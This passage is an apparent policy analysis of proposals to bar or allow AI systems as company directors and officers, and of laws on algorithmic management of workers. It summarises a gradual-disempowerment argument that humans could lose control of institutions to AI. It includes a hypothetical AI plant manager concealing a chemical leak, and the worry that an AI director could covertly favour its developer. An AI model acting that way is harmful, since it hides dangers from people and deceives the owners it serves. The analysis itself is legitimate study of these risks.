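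This advantage is smaller for lower-level positions. Public registers list directors in many countries, but nobody keeps a register of warehouse managers, and people can dispute what counts as a "similar role", which a clear rule is meant to prevent. A clear rule also needs somebody to enforce it. Kazakhstan's rule that directors must be natural persons is very clear, yet SKAI has held its seat for more than a year. The Ohio bill would be easier to enforce if it told the state's business registry to reject filings that name an AI system, or if it set a fine.

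### Appointments that are hard to reverse

An AI appointment can be hard to undo in practice because the people who used to know how to do the job may be gone. Shareholders can generally vote a director out, and a board can dismiss an officer, but neither power restores that lost knowledge. If the bakery chain let its regional managers go five years ago, nobody may remember which suppliers deliver late or why the Sunday prices are different.

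Human skills can start to decline before the AI system arrives. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training humans to do it and humans stop wanting to learn it, which makes the takeover more likely.

A ban would cause little disruption now, because few AI systems hold office. If it turns out to be a mistake, a legislature can repeal it, though companies will have spent some years with worse management than they could have had. A mistaken decision to wait may be harder to correct, since by then companies will depend on their AI managers and will lobby to keep them.

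But the dependence comes from the work an AI system does, whatever its title. The bakery's AI system holds no office and would be just as hard to replace. A title might plausibly increase the dependence, because a company that has made an AI system its head of operations has less reason to keep a human deputy in training, but this effect is much smaller than the one the argument starts from.

### Gradual disempowerment

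Kulveit and colleagues also make a much broader argument, in six steps, that humans could permanently lose control of their institutions even if no AI system tries to seize it.

One argument for barring AI from office begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want. They do this far from perfectly, and nothing guarantees that it will continue.

Institutions stay responsive to people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labour has been about 60% for over a century, so a business can't ignore people for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

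The third step is that replacing human work with AI weakens both kinds of influence. A strike has little force if the company doesn't need the strikers, and people without wages can't do much by boycotting a shop.

Institutions already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. A human plant manager told to hide a chemical leak might refuse, resign or call a journalist, while an AI system in the same post might carry out the instruction efficiently.

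Fifth, trouble in one institution spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money to influence laws and public opinion, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think.

If all this happens at once, people may become unable to command resources or influence what happens to them, and might struggle even to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues count that outcome as an existential catastrophe, and they think it could happen even if each AI system does what its designers intend.

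Competition drives the process. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, so no company can safely hold back alone. This is a good reason for a law, which would bind competitors as well. The argument is weaker for a state law, because American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to questions about a company's directors and officers. An Ohio firm that wanted an AI chief operating officer could probably avoid a state ban by reincorporating elsewhere.

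The third step is the most open to doubt. Pensioners keep their votes and a good deal of political influence, although few employers need their labour. If voting can protect them, it might protect everyone. The likely reply is that pensioners live in countries that still need other people's work, so their case doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed. Kulveit and colleagues also concede that institutions run by humans have committed atrocities, including genocide, but argue that even those institutions relied on people, which limited what they could do and how long they could last.

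Even if the argument is right, it only partly supports a ban on AI office-holders. It is about human participation in general, and directors and officers are a tiny share of the workforce. A company with human directors and no other human staff would comply with the Ohio bill and still hardly need people. Directors and officers do set a company's aims, so human participation may matter more in those positions than in others. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that humans could keep up with AI labour well enough to oversee it. If they are right, human directors would have little to do except give formal approval.

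### Jobs reserved for humans

If participation is what matters, laws that reserve ordinary jobs for humans may do more than laws about boards. California enacted several in September 2026. According to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), one requires public school employees and contractors to be human, another prevents administrators from replacing California State University faculty with AI, and a third keeps licensed healthcare workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings.

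The school law, like the Ohio bill, restricts who can hold a position, but it covers people who do the daily work as well as those in charge of it. The clinical law regulates who makes the decision, so a hospital could presumably comply while using AI for almost everything that leads up to it. Missouri's SB 1012 had a similar provision, under which licensed professionals would have kept final authority over their diagnoses and recommendations. California's SB 947, on discipline and dismissal, also regulates decisions.

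Unlike the Ohio and Missouri bills, the California laws also had a large group of people with a direct interest in passing them. Unions had campaigned for similar protections for years. Few people fear losing a board seat to an AI system, and those who might usually have influence, but so far they have not asked for protection.

### Three objections

The law already mostly bars AI systems from serving as directors, but an explicit ban would remove some doubt. It would rule out Samruk-Kazyna's argument that a special statute displaces the general rule, and it would still apply if AI systems later became legal persons.

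A ban would add most to existing law for positions below the board, where present rules are looser, but the Ohio bill is least clear about these positions because it doesn't define "manager". The Missouri Senate made its rule clearer by dropping managers and most officers from the list of barred positions. For companies, though, the narrower rule added little to existing law beyond barring AI from serving as chief executive.

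Critics of the Ohio bill object more often to its definition of AI. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, told Ohio legislators that the definition could cover any software based on data or rules. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University and likes much of the bill, told the Ohio Capital Journal that it would include spellcheck and GPS navigation. They are right about the wording, but it hardly affects the ban on office, because nobody would appoint such simple software to office anyway. The broad definition does matter for the liability and supervision clauses, which would apply to every business that uses a spreadsheet with formulas.

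Missouri's drafters tried two remedies. The *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* added a second condition, that the system must autonomously perform functions that "materially influence real-world decisions or actions" affecting people, property or rights. This would exclude most spellcheckers. The *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* borrowed the federal definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. A GPS device recommends routes, so this definition may not solve Scott's problem. Claggett promised in November 2025 to tighten Ohio's definition, but the committee has not yet voted on new text.

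The strongest objection to a ban on titles is that it doesn't change who has practical control. The bakery chain already complies with the Ohio bill because its human managing director holds the office and signs the contracts. The property company also complies, even though its seven directors adopt everything their AI adviser recommends.

Supporters can answer that a human with legal power can still refuse. The managing director could reject a contract tomorrow without anyone first changing the law or the company's constitution. Ohio's bill would also require owners to supervise their AI systems, and that duty would apply to the bakery whatever titles it used. This is a fair reply if the managing director would notice a bad contract among the sixty that arrive each day. A ban can't settle whether human office-holders in that position keep real control, which is a question of evidence.

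The committee text of Missouri's SB 1012 came closer to meeting the objection. Besides covering titles, it would have forbidden companies to authorize an AI system to make final decisions on matters such as major transactions and financial reporting. A board could not have resolved in advance to let software decide whether to buy a competitor. But the directors of the property company agree with the adviser and then make every final decision themselves, so the company could have carried on as before.

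## The case for letting AI hold office

People outside the property company's boardroom may not know how much influence its AI adviser has. Some legal scholars would rather let such a system hold a board seat openly. *Codifying Command* (Kelley, 2026) proposes changing American corporate law to let an AI system sit and vote on a board alongside human directors. *Beyond Human Oversight* (Daeenabi, 2025) would let each company decide whether to appoint AI systems, or other companies, as directors.

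Kelley suggests three workarounds until legislatures act: a power of attorney that authorizes the AI system to act, a company formed as a "wrapper" around it, and bylaws that delegate decisions to it. These look weak for a Delaware board, where directors can't let anyone else, even a human, vote in their place. A company can't be a director, so wrapping the system in one doesn't help, and bylaws can't override the statute that gives the board its powers. Kelley accepts that present law limits AI to non-voting roles, so the proposal depends on changing the statute.

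### What an AI director could add

Boards meet rarely and depend on management for their facts. Apple's full board met only four times in 2018, according to Best Lawyers. An AI director could read every contract and complaint instead of a summary. This only works if management doesn't control which records it sees, so its right to see them may matter more than its seat on the board.

A more ambitious argument for letting AI hold office concerns independence. Stock exchanges and courts rely on independent directors to check what executives do. Resnick (2026), in *The Independence Illusion*, argues that people reach a board by getting along with the managers they will later monitor, and that no disclosure rule can fix this. The payments company Block paid $300 million for Tidal, a struggling music service owned by a friend of Block's head, Jack Dorsey. A court called the deal "a terrible business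 decision" but dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, because friendship alone is not a disqualifying conflict in Delaware. In another case, a director who co-owned a private plane with the interested party did not qualify as independent.

An AI director has no friends on the board and no career to protect. Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, would therefore give such systems fiduciary duties of their own, and Resnick thinks they could meet the ideal of independence better than any human. They may inherit their designers' biases, but Resnick argues that people can find and correct those, whereas "We cannot patch a friendship." This argument has some merit, because an auditor could show an AI director the Tidal deal a thousand times, changing only the seller's name, and see whether its answer changed, which nobody can do with a human director. But people who can correct a system can also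 corrupt it, and a chief executive might be able to edit an AI director's instructions.

Boards also suffer from groupthink, where nobody wants to spoil an agreement. An AI director can object without social consequences. Bana and Julka describe an experiment at Giesswein, an Austrian company, in which researchers brought AI into executive meetings. It led executives to consider options they might have missed and slowed them down enough to think, although this depended on their questioning its answers. The benefit came from the system's contributions to the discussion, which don't require a vote.

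An open appointment might also be better than hidden influence. Shareholders who knew that an AI system held a seat could ask who built it and vote it out. They can't do that with the property company's adviser, which they have probably never heard of. A seat doesn't guarantee openness, though. SKAI's appointment to the Kazakh fund's board was public, but the government's account of its first meeting gives no vote tally.

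### Boards for hire

Daeenabi also appeals to freedom of contract. American corporate law consists largely of default rules that companies can change, and Daeenabi is unconvinced by the usual reasons for making the natural-person rule an exception. The law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson made a similar argument more than a decade ago without mentioning AI. In *Boards-R-Us*, Henderson (2013) imagines a law under which companies could hire only lawyers who practise alone. Lawyers and clients would both object, since a firm can pool expertise and has a reputation to lose. Yet companies have to assemble their boards from about ten part-time individuals.

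Bainbridge and Henderson later wrote that boards fail "because they are comprised exclusively of human beings". They would let shareholders hire a firm, which they call a board service provider, to act as the entire board. Providers would compete on price and quality, and Henderson thinks courts may be more willing to enforce duties against a firm than against individuals. Although neither proposed it, a provider could also run an AI system and accept financial liability for it, which would give people a firm to sue.

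Stevelman and Haan (2019), in *Board Governance for the Twenty-First Century*, object that the real deliberation would happen inside the provider, among employees who owe their duties to the provider, not the client. Courts judge directors' care largely by how they deliberated, but would have no board minutes to examine in this case. Stevelman and Haan also report that Bainbridge and Henderson thought a board mixing humans with a provider was probably unworkable. Kelley also wants a mixed board, but one AI director would presumably disrupt it less than an outside firm with its own staff and procedures.

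Freedom of contract lets shareholders accept the risk of an AI director for themselves, but not on behalf of outsiders, such as people who live near the company's factory. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do already has too little reason to prevent it, and letting its owners choose directors more freely doesn't change that.

### Rhee's value test

A company can use an AI system without appointing it to an office, so the system's usefulness alone doesn't justify an appointment. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, says a company can use AI as a tool, which helps human workers, or as a "serf", which replaces them but still belongs to the company. Rhee would make it a manager, with legal personhood and authority to run the firm, only if that created more value than either of those uses.

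Rhee expects a sufficiently advanced system to pass. If humans controlled its every step, it would achieve little more than they could. It would draw no salary, and since it has no use for wealth, it would have less reason to enrich itself at the owners' expense. An AI manager would also spare humans the liability that comes with the job. Rhee gives the example of a trading platform whose owners mainly want to use it. Under present law, a person has to manage the platform and risks a lawsuit if it malfunctions.

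Appointing an AI as a manager saves less on salaries than it seems to, because an AI used as a tool draws no salary either. The company saves only the pay of the human who supervises the tool, and it loses that supervision. Rhee concedes that the gain disappears if the seller charges as much as a human manager would cost. The argument also depends on an AI manager keeping its value with use, which is unlikely when developers replace their models every few months.

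The saving on liability benefits the owners, but not necessarily society. If the platform loses $20 million of its users' money and nobody has to pay, the users bear the loss. Rhee recognizes this and wants a fund to pay such claims, but contributions to the fund would use up some of the saving. The test then depends mostly on whether an AI system makes better decisions when humans intervene less.

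Despite this enthusiasm, Rhee opposes AI directors and officers in corporations, because corporations affect too many people and AI managers are "a moral blackbox". Rhee cites Johnson & Johnson, which recalled all its Tylenol in 1982, at a heavy loss, after a criminal had poisoned some of it. But Rhee also cites Ford's cost-benefit analysis of its exploding Pintos, which shows that human leadership doesn't guarantee good ethics.

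Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, doubts that AI control would be such a radical change. In Watson's account, business corporations have been separate from human beings since the seventeenth century, when boards began to serve the shareholders' capital rather than the shareholders themselves. That may describe the director's role fairly, but a human director can still refuse to put capital first, and a developer might build an AI director that is unable to refuse.

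### The conditions

Rhee would allow AI managers only in private firms that aren't corporations, such as partnerships and LLCs, and would exclude very large ones. Rhee suggests limits of $10 billion in assets, $1 billion in net assets and 5,000 employees. A corporation could still own a smaller subsidiary with an AI manager.

Each firm would have to register with the federal government, so that customers and suppliers could find out that an AI system was running it. Insurance and a liability fund would pay for any harm the AI system caused, since it would have no money of its own. A majority of the other managers, partners or members could vote to remove the system, and no contract could take that power away. Watson reports that John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller, who wrote about "self-driving corporations" in 2019, would also require insurance and hold the company, not the vendor, liable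 for failures.

Kelley wants AI to complement human directors, which implies that it would have human colleagues, though not necessarily a human majority. More recently, Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, adds that owners should approve certain matters themselves and monitor the AI manager closely. Their potential liability to outsiders would give them a reason to do so. This is sensible, but it undercuts the earlier article, which counted relief from liability among the main benefits of appointing AI.

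Easy removal also conflicts with independence. If the human directors can dismiss an AI director whenever they like, it depends on the people it is supposed to check. One compromise would let the human directors suspend it in an emergency but leave dismissal to the shareholders.

### Loyalty without fear of punishment

In a 2024 article, Rhee argues that breaches of duty come mostly from human faults such as greed, carelessness and divided loyalty. The rules of fiduciary law are fairly simple, and Rhee thinks a well-trained AI system without those faults would follow them more faithfully than people do. The threat of punishment that helps to keep human directors loyal would have little effect on an AI director, but Rhee argues that one would also need less deterrence.

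That answer shifts the problem to the developer. As the law firm ZwillGen points out, a developer might build in aims that shape a system's recommendations long before any client uses it. The developer also owes end users no fiduciary duty. Suppose an AI director comes from a firm that also sells cloud computing, and the board has to choose a cloud provider. A human director with a stake in a bidder would have to declare it, but the AI director might favour its maker without anyone on the board being able to tell.

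Proponents can reply that companies could audit the system, change vendors, require the vendor to declare its interests, and let only the shareholders change the AI director's instructions. These measures would help, but they take work. Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that fiduciary duties let people trust an agent even when they can't watch it closely. A board that has to keep testing its AI director loses some of the time it hoped to save. Rhee's 2026 chapter takes the problem more seriously than the earlier article did. It discusses AI whose conduct diverges from the owners' interests, and it calls an AI manager that can't fulfil a manager's duties "a nonstarter".

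### The same model on many boards

Even a rule requiring a human majority could fail if directors rely on the same model. Suppose a board has four humans and one AI director, and two of the humans ask the AI director's underlying model how to vote and follow its advice. That model determines three of the five votes, although the public register shows four human directors.

When many companies use the same model, their mistakes may coincide. Human boards also make bad decisions, but they don't all make the same one at once. If fifty banks had AI directors built on a model that underestimated the risk of a certain kind of loan, they might all buy those loans at the same time. Stevelman and Haan had a similar worry, that a few board service providers would end up serving many public companies. They also note that American antitrust law restricts the same director from serving competing companies.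 It's unclear whether that restriction would cover two rivals whose AI directors ran on the same model, even if both systems kept reaching the same conclusions about prices.

Coinciding mistakes would also undermine the liability fund. Suppose 200 firms with AI managers each face a 1% chance per year of a $5 million claim, and each pays $100,000 into a shared fund. The fund holds $20 million, and an average year brings two claims, totaling $10 million. If the claims are unrelated, the fund falls short in about one year in twenty. If they all come from a flaw in a shared model, there is a 1% chance each year that all 200 firms face a claim at once, for a total of $1 billion. The fund could pay 2% of that.

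Boards that only take advice from the same model run much the same risk, so the risk isn't a reason to bar AI from office in particular. Proponents can even use it to argue for appointing AI openly. Nobody keeps a list of which models advise boards, but if Rhee's federal register also listed the model each firm used, regulators could see how many firms depended on the same one and set a limit.

### A duty to consult AI

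Directors may eventually have to consult AI whether or not it can hold office. At present, American directors are generally liable for carelessness only if they were grossly negligent, and for poor oversight only if they failed utterly. Siebecker, in *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, argues that directors should sometimes have to show that they used AI tools or had a sound reason not to. The longer article behind this proposal, *Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law*, suggests that courts could treat ignoring widely available analytics, or the warnings they produce, as a breach of duty. Boards that adopted advanced systems in good faith would get some protection, and the requirements would vary with a company's size and complexity.

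In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without a proper valuation. If an AI system can produce a rough valuation in minutes, directors have less excuse for not asking for one.

A duty to consult an AI system risks becoming, in practice, a duty to obey it. If a decision turns out to be wrong, a director who followed the system's advice can point to that advice, while one who overruled it has to explain why. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, however, Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that courts should continue deferring to directors only where AI informs human judgment and does not replace it. A board could probably satisfy both the duty to consult and this condition by recording what the system recommended and why the directors agreed or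 disagreed.

### A vote or just advice

If directors consult AI properly, it isn't obvious what giving it a vote would add. *AI and Corporate Governance*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that AI could finally let boards provide the informed and independent oversight they were meant to.

An AI system can improve a board's decisions more by advising than by voting. Suppose five human directors each judge a deal correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote is then right about 84% of the time. Replacing one of them with an AI director that is right 90% of the time raises this to 89%. If the AI system instead only advises the four remaining humans, and they follow its advice unless all four disagree with it, they are right about 92% of the time. This is because its advice carries more weight than one vote would, while the humans can still correct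 some of its mistakes.

This works only if the four form their own views before they see the advice and know roughly how reliable the system is. If they just adopt its recommendations, they are right 90% of the time, the same as the system alone.

Proponents can reply that advice is easy to suppress. A chief executive can leave an unwelcome analysis out of the board papers, or keep rephrasing the question until the AI gives the desired answer. A director is harder to ignore, because directors have a right to information and their votes go into the minutes. But a law could give a non-voting AI observer direct access to the company's records and require the minutes to include its advice. The observer still couldn't break a tie, but shareholders might prefer the deciding vote to come from somebody they can question afterwards.

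## The case for regulating decisions about workers instead of titles

Software already sets some warehouse workers' shifts, pace and performance scores, and it makes little difference to them whether an AI system votes on the board or only advises it. Unions and some legislators therefore want to regulate decisions about workers, above all decisions to discipline or dismiss them, instead of AI systems' titles. California took this approach on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which its author calls the No Robo Bosses Act.

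### How software manages people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, discipline or dismiss workers. A courier's phone tracks her location, a scanner times each parcel, and a program on an office computer records what the user does. The software uses this data to assign work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators, describes a hotel system that sends housekeepers instructions based on check-ins and service requests, and reorders their tasks as conditions change. A similar product for security guards assigns patrols and alerts supervisors to delays.

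Software can use the same data to score workers. One product ranks office workers by productivity and distraction, and another includes a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups of employees who might organize. Scores can then determine who gets the next good shift, a bonus or a warning. On an app, the last step is deactivation, when the platform closes a worker's account so they can no longer work through it.

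Software that does all this has much of a supervisor's practical control without a formal appointment. It can also act without a human decision. The California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), an official analysis of an earlier bill, describes how a software developer lost his job because of an error in his employer's system. The system locked him out of his office and workstation without human intervention, and he missed three weeks of paid work before the company resolved the problem. A ban like Ohio's on AI in office would not have helped him, because the software had no formal position.

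### How common it is

In 2025, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published the best-known figures on the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. It surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 such uses. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15.

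These figures are high partly because the OECD's definition is broad enough to include tools that only collect data. EPRS (2025), a study from the European Parliament's research service, shows how much survey results depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. The table adds figures from AIM-WORK, a survey of workers in every EU country. They come from *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a report by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research arm.

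| Survey | Unit | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Firms in four EU countries | 79% use at least one tool |
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | EU workers | 42.3% affected |
| AIM-WORK, 2024–25 | EU workers | 24% have their schedules set automatically, 21% their tasks |
| European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks, 2024 | EU firms | 14.5% use algorithmic management |

The AIM-WORK figures are the most useful for this question because they show how many people have a particular decision made for them by software. Software assigns shifts to about a quarter of EU workers. Only 2% work under all the main types of digital monitoring and algorithmic management.

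Automated discipline seems to be much rarer. Across the OECD's six countries, 14% of firms had tools to sanction poor performance, while 23% had tools to reward good work. The unions prefer a survey by the website ResumeBuilder with more alarming results, but the OECD's survey is much more careful. In ResumeBuilder's survey, 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, including raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those managers let it make final decisions with no human input.

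### What it does to workers

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the AIM-WORK data to compare working conditions under different kinds of algorithmic management. Workers managed this way tended to have less autonomy and more stress, and found it harder to take breaks. The links were strongest where software gave instructions on how to do a task or how fast to work, and they grew when several tools were used on the same person.

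These are correlations, and firms that already work their staff hard may be more likely to buy the software. The results also varied considerably between countries. A Norwegian survey in a study from the think tank FEPS found similar problems, but fewer where employees had influence over decisions at work. So at least some of the harm probably comes from how employers use the tools.

Experiments can separate cause from correlation, though usually in artificial settings. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do repeated production tasks in the computer game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. This is a problem for any law that relies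 on workers to complain, because people may put up with treatment from software that they would resent from a human.

AI decisions about workers have mixed effects on their work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people who knew an AI would judge their work produced more of it, but of lower quality for a given quantity. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where some analysts got their case lists from managers and others from an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Adding a suggested completion date to a case, which doesn't require sophisticated software, raised that share by about 4 points.

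Adding a human supervisor doesn't necessarily fix what people dislike about being monitored by AI. Nikolova asked 2,172 Dutch adults to rate hypothetical jobs that differed only in who supervised safety. They expected less satisfaction and less meaning from jobs with AI monitoring, and adding a human supervisor to the AI made no difference. So a right to human review may protect workers against mistakes without making the job any better.

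### California's SB 947

GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the law as Newsom signed it. The law covers both public and private employers and applies to any "automated decision system", which it defines as software that uses AI, statistics or data analytics to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation. The output must assist or replace human judgment and materially affect people. Spam filters, calculators and databases don't count.

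An employer may not rely *solely* on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on the system's output, it must have a human corroborate the decision and give the employee written notice. If the system only contributes to the decision, neither duty applies.

Much therefore depends on "primarily", which the law doesn't define. Say the bakery chain's software gives a cashier a score of 31 out of 100, and a regional manager dismisses her after reading the score and skimming her file. Whether the chain relied primarily on the software depends on what influenced the manager most, and the manager may not know. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, made this objection a month before the signing.

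The law deals with the problem by shifting the burden of proof. In a case about sole reliance or missing corroboration, once somebody shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A cautious employer will therefore have a human check any dismissal in which a score played a part. But the cashier first has to find out that there was a score, and the chain must send her the notice only if it relied primarily on the software. If the chain privately decides that it relied mainly on the manager's judgment, she may never learn that she had anything to contest.

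#### What the reviewer must consult

Under the law, the reviewer may use evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, but may instead rely on "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output". The bakery's reviewer could therefore check the cashier's score against the till records behind it, find that they match and confirm the dismissal, even if a slower colleague had been using her login.

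How a reviewer checks the software's findings matters most when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 employees falsify their hours. The company's software catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 people. About two-thirds of the 293 people flagged are therefore innocent. A reviewer who only rereads the time records will see the same suspicious pattern the software found. A reviewer who also asks a supervisor whether each person was at work could clear many of the innocent employees.

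The employer may not use the output to discipline or dismiss anyone if the reviewer can't corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. This is the law's strongest protection, though the employer chooses the reviewer.

#### Notice, penalties and start date

The employer must give the employee the notice with the decision, as a separate document in plain language. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output, and provide a contact for questions. The employee can then ask for a description of the personal data the system used. Employers may not retaliate against anyone who uses these rights.

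The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. That penalty can be too low to make compliance the cheaper option. If a proper review takes three hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour, it costs $150. If the state catches one violation in ten, skipping the review costs $50 on average, or $100 if the missing notice counts as a second violation. For a large employer, the main deterrent is the injunction, punitive damages and legal fees that the commissioner or prosecutor can seek in court.

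The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Unions can waive it in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management, and it exempts some defence and aviation work under federal rules or contracts.

California's privacy regulations will apply to many of the same employers from 1 January 2027. As the Business Software Alliance describes them, they cover software that makes significant decisions without human involvement, including decisions about pay and the assignment of work. Businesses must notify people beforehand and let them opt out or appeal to a human. The regulations are stricter than SB 947 about what counts as human involvement, since the reviewer must understand the output, analyse other relevant information and have authority to change the result. But a company that meets this standard is exempt from the regulations, while SB 947 still applies if the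 reviewer relies mainly on the software.

### What changed after the 2025 veto

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. He agreed that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers, but he objected to requiring notice for "even the most innocuous tools" and to restricting the use of customer ratings, which he thought could help employers reward good work. He also wanted to see how the privacy regulations worked first.

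| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Workers, including independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Yes, and employers must list all their systems | No |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No restriction |
| What the reviewer consults | The output and any other relevant information | The system's own data or other evidence |
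| Output that a human can't corroborate | No express ban | Employer may not use it |
| Employee's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |

Some of these cuts came late. In June 2026, SB 947 still covered contractors and deactivation and required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". It also banned employers from using predictions of workers' behaviour in employment decisions. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) replace "worker" with "employee" and drop all but one of the references to deactivation. The remaining one is in the clause on burden of proof, presumably by oversight. An earlier amendment had removed workers' own right to sue employers.

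The change from "worker" to "employee" is the most important. Uber and Lyft, which both opposed the June version, treat their California drivers as independent contractors, so the law does not protect them, even though they may never have met a human supervisor. It does protect a hotel housekeeper who has a human supervisor on site.

### The European rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers only people who work through digital platforms, whether they are employees or self-employed. Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that causes equivalent harm. The platform must give written reasons, and if the worker requests a review, it must reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the system must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish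 them for doing so.

California's SB 947 lets employers rely mainly on software if a human corroborates the result, whereas the directive requires a human to take the decision. In practice the difference may be small, since an employee who clicks "confirm" two hundred times a day has formally taken each of those decisions. The directive's protection for staff who override the system probably matters more than its wording about who decides, and SB 947 has no clear equivalent.

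The directive takes effect through national laws, and most are late. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before the deadline, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) adds Lithuania. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Those in the other 23 countries generally can't invoke the directive against a private platform until their parliaments act.

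Subcontracting may weaken the coming national laws. German food delivery platforms often leave hiring to other firms, so one company's software directs the courier while another company is responsible as the employer. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied to every kind of work since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as dismissal plainly does. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Fines can reach €20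 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with California's $500.

Article 22 is weak because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An employer who puts a human between the score and the dismissal can argue that the article no longer applies, although courts have begun to ask whether such a review was merely symbolic. SB 947 is better on this point because its duties still apply when a human takes part but relies mainly on the software.

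The EU's AI Act regulates the system more than the individual decision. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit people, to decide on promotion or dismissal, to assign tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. Employers will have to tell workers before using such a system and give competent people real authority to oversee it. Developers will have to design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

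The Act doesn't reserve any of these decisions for humans. It also doesn't cover some of the software that manages people because, as the OECD points out, algorithmic management doesn't have to use AI. For example, a roster program that follows fixed rules can cancel a shift as effectively as an AI system can.

### What unions and employers argue

The unions argue that employers have always wanted faster and cheaper work, but software lets them pursue it with new power, speed and secrecy. Their coalition's main example is Amazon's warehouses, where algorithmic speed quotas led workers to skip bathroom breaks. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, made the moral case by saying that "bosses should have souls" (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

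The warehouse example supports regulating the pace of work better than it supports SB 947, which doesn't cover pace. (California regulates warehouse quotas under a separate law.) A better example for SB 947 is a delivery company whose van cameras penalized drivers when other cars cut them off. The drivers lost bonuses, though a person watching the footage would have quickly seen that they weren't at fault.

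Employers' groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that the June version was too broad, covering low-risk tools and businesses of every size, and that any misstep could lead to a costly lawsuit. The Business Software Alliance added that one dismissal might fall under several sets of California rules, each with its own definitions. The complaint about overlap is fair, and SB 947 only partly addresses it by excusing employers from some duplicate notices. The complaint about cost is weaker now that the law no longer requires notice before use or allows private lawsuits.

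Employers also argue that the bill would discourage tools that reduce bias. In the OECD's survey, American managers commonly thought that algorithmic management made decisions less biased, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase in bias. Amazon abandoned a plan to automate hiring after finding that its system, trained on résumés mostly from men, was excluding women. A company can test software for this kind of fault before using it. SB 947 requires a human check on individual dismissals, which doesn't discourage such testing.

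### Why decisions rather than titles

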